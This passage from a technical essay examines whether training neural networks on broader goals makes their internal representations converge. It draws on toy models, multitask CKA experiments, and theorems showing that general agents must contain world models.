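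Let the state of the world be three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. An agent is any system that answers questions about the state and stores exactly what it needs to answer them. Agent A needs only $x_1$, and agent B needs only $x_2$. If the variables are independent, what A stores carries no information about what B stores, even though both agents learn about the same world.

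Agents C and D have broader goals. C has to report $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. D has to report the products $x_1x_2$ (which shows whether the first two variables are equal), $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. They have no goal in common, but D's answers also determine the whole state. Dividing $x_1x_2x_3$ by $x_1x_2$ gives $x_3$, and the other two variables follow. What either agent has stored can therefore be worked out from what the other has stored, so they store the same information.

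Now suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. A and B then store the same thing, and broader goals can't make them agree any further, although they would give the agents more to agree about. For cases in between, let $q$ be the probability that $x_2$ equals $x_1$. A and B each store one bit of information, of which they have in common

$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

| How often $x_2$ equals $x_1$ | Shared by A and B (narrow goals) | Shared by C and D (broad goals) | Rise with breadth |
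|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 90% | 53% | 100% | 47 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The effect of breadth therefore depends on the world. Even within one world, the credit can be ambiguous. Suppose we start from A and B with independent variables. Either broadening the goals or making $x_2$ equal $x_1$ would raise the shared content to 100 percent. If we make both changes, the first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders would give breadth half the credit, but that split is only a convention.

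Li and colleagues built images from shapes, digits and colors, which is close to the case where the variables are independent. The networks they trained on shape did share almost nothing with those they trained on digit.

### Breadth as a cause

A factor can be a cause if changing it alone changes the outcome, even if no fixed percentage of the outcome can be credited to it. Park's experiment with cities comes close to testing this, because it changes the number of tasks while keeping the world the same. CKA was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, but above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations when networks were trained on two tasks.

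Park also compared networks that had learned the same tasks from different random starts. They too became more alike as the number of tasks rose, and with two tasks their similarity score was always at least 0.89. This is close to the comparison missing from the experiments with shapes, digits and colors. Both networks in each pair had the same goals, so greater overlap between their goals can't explain the rise in similarity.

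More varied training examples could still explain the remaining similarity. Every network was trained on 42 million rows of text, but Park generated only one million distinct rows per task. Training on one task therefore repeated each row 42 times, while training on two tasks used twice as many distinct rows, repeated 21 times each. The linear theory predicts that more distinct samples make networks more alike even when the task stays the same. The right comparison for a two-task network would be a network trained on two million distinct rows of a single task.

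The size of the effect also varies with the world the networks are trained on. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on properties of permutations (orderings of a list of numbers), such as how many times a number is immediately followed by a smaller one. CKA between networks trained on one property each averaged 0.14 if the properties were directly related mathematically and 0.09 otherwise. The averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 between networks trained on four properties each, with none in common.

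This is a rise of roughly two to four times, but it ends far below the 0.85 that Park found. The figures also come from separate experiments, which Meng and colleagues designed to study related properties, not breadth. They gave every network the same number of training steps, so networks trained on more properties got less training on each. They acknowledge that the number of tasks therefore also affects how well a network learns them.

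Linear readouts suggest why the narrow networks had so little in common. These readouts measured how well a network's last layer predicted properties it had not learned. The average $R^2$ was 0.21 after training on one property, about the same as for an untrained network, and 0.31 after training on eight. Counting descents evidently requires little of what the other properties depend on. In a similar experiment with integers, $R^2$ rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with 16 in transformers, but a simpler kind of network showed no such trend. The effect of breadth may therefore depend on architecture as well.

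These experiments are good evidence that training on more tasks can make networks more alike. They don't show how large the effect would be in other worlds, let alone in models trained on the web.

### Joint credit for breadth and the world

One could object that breadth doesn't itself make networks similar. It only determines how much of the world's structure a network learns, and networks agree because they learn the same structure. If C and D were trained on data from two unrelated worlds, their goals would be just as broad, but they would share nothing. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues created a real counterpart to this case by training networks on inputs with no common features. Even with identical labels, there was no reason to expect those networks to be alike.

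This view also explains why the number of tasks is a poor guide. Xie and colleagues' networks learned a lot from judging distance alone, and the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues depends on whether the tasks span the latent variables.

Meng and colleagues show that the relation between two tasks affects how alike the networks trained on them are. Every permutation has an inverse, and the number of descents in a permutation equals the number of recoils in its inverse. A network trained on descents and one trained on recoils were more alike when one received each permutation and the other received its inverse, so that both tasks had the same answer. For all eight relations they tested, the correct transformation raised similarity, measured by CKA, compared with both no transformation and a wrong one.

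However, breadth seems to affect how a network arranges structure as well as how much it picks up. In Park's experiment, a linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from networks trained on any single task except line crossings, which networks could not learn as their only task. Adding a second task must therefore have changed how the networks arranged the map, not whether they had it. Joint credit explains well why networks share content, but it does not explain this effect on geometry.

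### Why released models can't settle it

A more skeptical position is that none of this helps with the models people actually use, because their breadth, size and training data have grown together. Suppose that the similarity $s$ between models depends on all three:

$$s=\alpha B+\beta N+\gamma D$$

Here $B$ is breadth, $N$ is size and $D$ is the amount of data, each on a suitable scale. If the three always rise in step, we can estimate only the sum $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ by comparing released models, so breadth could account for all of the growth in similarity or none of it. Huh and colleagues' comparison of 78 vision models has this problem because the models differ in architecture, objective and data at once. The multitask hypothesis doesn't separate the factors either, because Huh and colleagues count each training example, as well as each task, as a constraint on the representation.

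For language models, training data and breadth of goals are more than correlated, because the text determines what the model has to predict. A model trained only on records of chess games has narrow goals, even though it uses the same loss function as a model trained on the web. Adding recipes to its training text gives it more data and more varied tasks at once.

The causes could still be separated by experiment. For example, an experimenter could train two language models of the same size on the same text, counting errors only on numbers for one model and on every word for the other. The models would then differ in breadth of goals but not in size or input. This would be expensive with very large models, but possible. But the experiment couldn't give a percentage that holds for other data, for the reason the three variables illustrate.

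### What competence requires an agent to know

Two theorems suggest a more general argument. If an agent needs a model of its world to be competent at enough things, then all sufficiently competent agents in the same world must share that model, however they were built.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent with a single goal that must act in many versions of its environment. The environment is a causal network, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. An experimenter can intervene on the variables, for example by fixing one at a value, and tells the agent about each intervention. The agent then makes a decision, such as whether to treat a patient as high-risk. If the agent decides optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the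 causal network of all the variables that affect its goal.

The proof uses the mixture of interventions at which the agent switches from one decision to another. At that point both decisions are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. The result holds for almost all environments in which the decision doesn't alter the variables that matter. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall.

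Two robust agents can share knowledge that neither has a goal about. Suppose $x_3$ influences both $x_1$ and $x_2$. If agent A's goal depends only on $x_1$ and agent B's only on $x_2$, both must still learn how $x_3$ behaves. But A need not learn anything about $x_2$, since $x_2$ doesn't affect A's goal. The theorem guarantees agreement only about causes that the two goals have in common. It also shows that pursuing one goal in many environments can require broad knowledge, so breadth of goals isn't the only source of it.

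Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability $P$. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every such probability, with an error of at most

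$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent bets. Suppose an action opens a door 70 percent of the time. The agent has to try it ten times, and must commit in advance to opening the door either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A good agent bets on "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and on "at most $k$" from $k=7$, so the $k$ at which it switches shows roughly how often the action works. More attempts make the estimate more precise.

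For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n=51$ and 0.011 when $n=5{,}001$. Because each agent's estimate is within this bound of the same true probability, the estimates from two agents with completely different designs can differ by at most twice the bound. The number of goals matters less than whether they require planning ahead. The agents don't need to succeed at every possible goal, since the proof uses only a small set of these bets. But Richens and colleagues also prove that the probabilities can't be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it pursues them perfectly.

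Real agents do well at some goals and fail at others. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals, a case where the theorem guarantees nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't observe the full state, and to somewhat less general agents.

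Other extensions explain what a narrower agent must know. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that competence at a restricted set of goals implies a model of only part of the world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) develops guarantees for individual transitions, because general agents aren't equally competent at everything. Two agents with different strengths therefore have to agree only about the parts of the world that both handle well.

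In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that bet on whether certain events will follow certain actions, counting only bets with a reasonably clear answer. Nayebi concludes that if two agents do almost as well as possible on the same family of bets, and neither stores any distinction the bets don't require, then each agent's memory can be worked out exactly from the other's over the situations tested.

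The result holds only under demanding conditions. Trained networks often keep information that their task doesn't need, as the ReLU networks in the linear theory's experiments seemed to do. Nayebi also emphasizes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Still, the result supports the main argument for breadth, because capable agents have fewer ways to differ in what they know when their goals test more distinctions.

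### The same content in a different geometry

None of these theorems implies that the agents would score as similar. C and D fully satisfy Nayebi's conclusion, because each one's memory is a recoding of the other's. But if each stores its three answers in three separate units and the variables are independent, none of C's answers correlates with any of D's, so the CKA between them is exactly 0. RSA, computed over all pairs of the eight states, is −0.79. Two states that differ only in $x_2$ are as close as possible for C, because only one answer changes, but as far apart as possible for D, because all three change.

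Even networks with identical goals can represent the same inputs differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out every optimal solution for linear networks with one hidden layer and show that networks computing the same function can have almost any hidden geometry. They chose one solution whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. They also changed a trained nonlinear network until its representations of handwritten digits looked like two elephants, without changing how it classified any of the training images. Requiring a linear network to perform well on new data or to be robust to noisy inputs doesn't rule out such solutions.

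Robustness to noise in a network's own weights can make representations alike even when the task does not require them to be. In a chain of two weights with $w_1w_2=1$, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the second makes the hidden activation ten times larger. If each weight varies slightly at random, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Braun and colleagues prove that in their linear networks, the solutions least sensitive to such noise all have the same table of similarities between inputs. Favoring small weights or activations during training can have a similar effect. Networks trained on a single task may therefore look alike because of how people train them, not because the task allows only one representation.

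Robustness to weight noise doesn't make C and D more alike, because the geometry that resists the noise depends on the targets, and C and D have different targets. If both were linear networks with a separate input unit for each of the eight states, their most robust versions would still have a CKA of 0.

More goals could make the agents' representations more alike. Besides the three variables, an agent could report their three pairwise products and the product of all three, which makes seven uncorrelated answers. If two agents each store $n$ of these answers, chosen at random, their CKA averages $n/7$. Three well-chosen answers determine the whole state, but the average CKA for three answers is only 0.43, and it reaches 1 only when both agents store all seven. Additional goals can therefore keep making representations more alike even after the agents' answers determine the whole state. The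 second task may have had this effect in Park's experiment. Park's networks had no task in common, but most of their tasks depended on the cities' locations in related ways, so their answers were probably much less independent than C's and D's.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports experiments in which networks with very similar representations almost always performed similarly, but networks that performed similarly often had dissimilar representations.

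A score based on regression can mislead in the other direction. Braun and colleagues found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Representations that kept irrelevant information predicted others well because they contained more information. A network with broad goals could have the same advantage, so a rise in its regression score would not show that it had converged with other networks.

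The theorems also take the variables as given. Richens and Everitt start from a list of the environment's variables, and Richens and colleagues start from a list of its states and actions. The recovered models use these lists however the agents themselves represent the environment. C and D would both yield a correct model in terms of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, although D stores only products. The recovered models therefore agree partly because the investigator describes both agents in the same terms. Richens and colleagues recover the model from an agent's choices alone and point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a stronger claim because it concerns the distances inside the networks.

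### Results for and against breadth

If the similarity between networks depends on breadth, meaning the distinctions their tasks require them to make, we should expect different results than if it depends on the amount of data or the number of tasks.

| Change | Result that favors breadth | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Add tasks that need new distinctions, with the same inputs and equally many distinct examples | Networks with no task in common become more alike | The rise disappears once the examples are matched |
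| Add tasks that need no new distinctions | Little change | An equally large rise |
| Make the world's variables depend on one another | Broad goals add less similarity | The gain stays the same |
| Give narrow networks more data and more units | They stay different from one another | They become as alike as broad networks |

Breadth does not easily explain the second row, because Park's distance networks already contained the map, yet adding a second task made them much more like the others. Unless the additional examples explain this, the networks became more alike because they had to use the same knowledge in several ways, not because they had to know more. The permutation networks fit the breadth explanation better, since training on more properties made further properties easier to read from them.

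The third row would be easy to test with shapes, digits and colors. If each shape always appeared with the same digit, a network trained on shapes and one trained on digits would have to make the same distinctions. Their CKA should then rise from 0.01 to about the CKA between two networks both trained on shapes, and adding color to both networks' tasks should raise it only slightly more.
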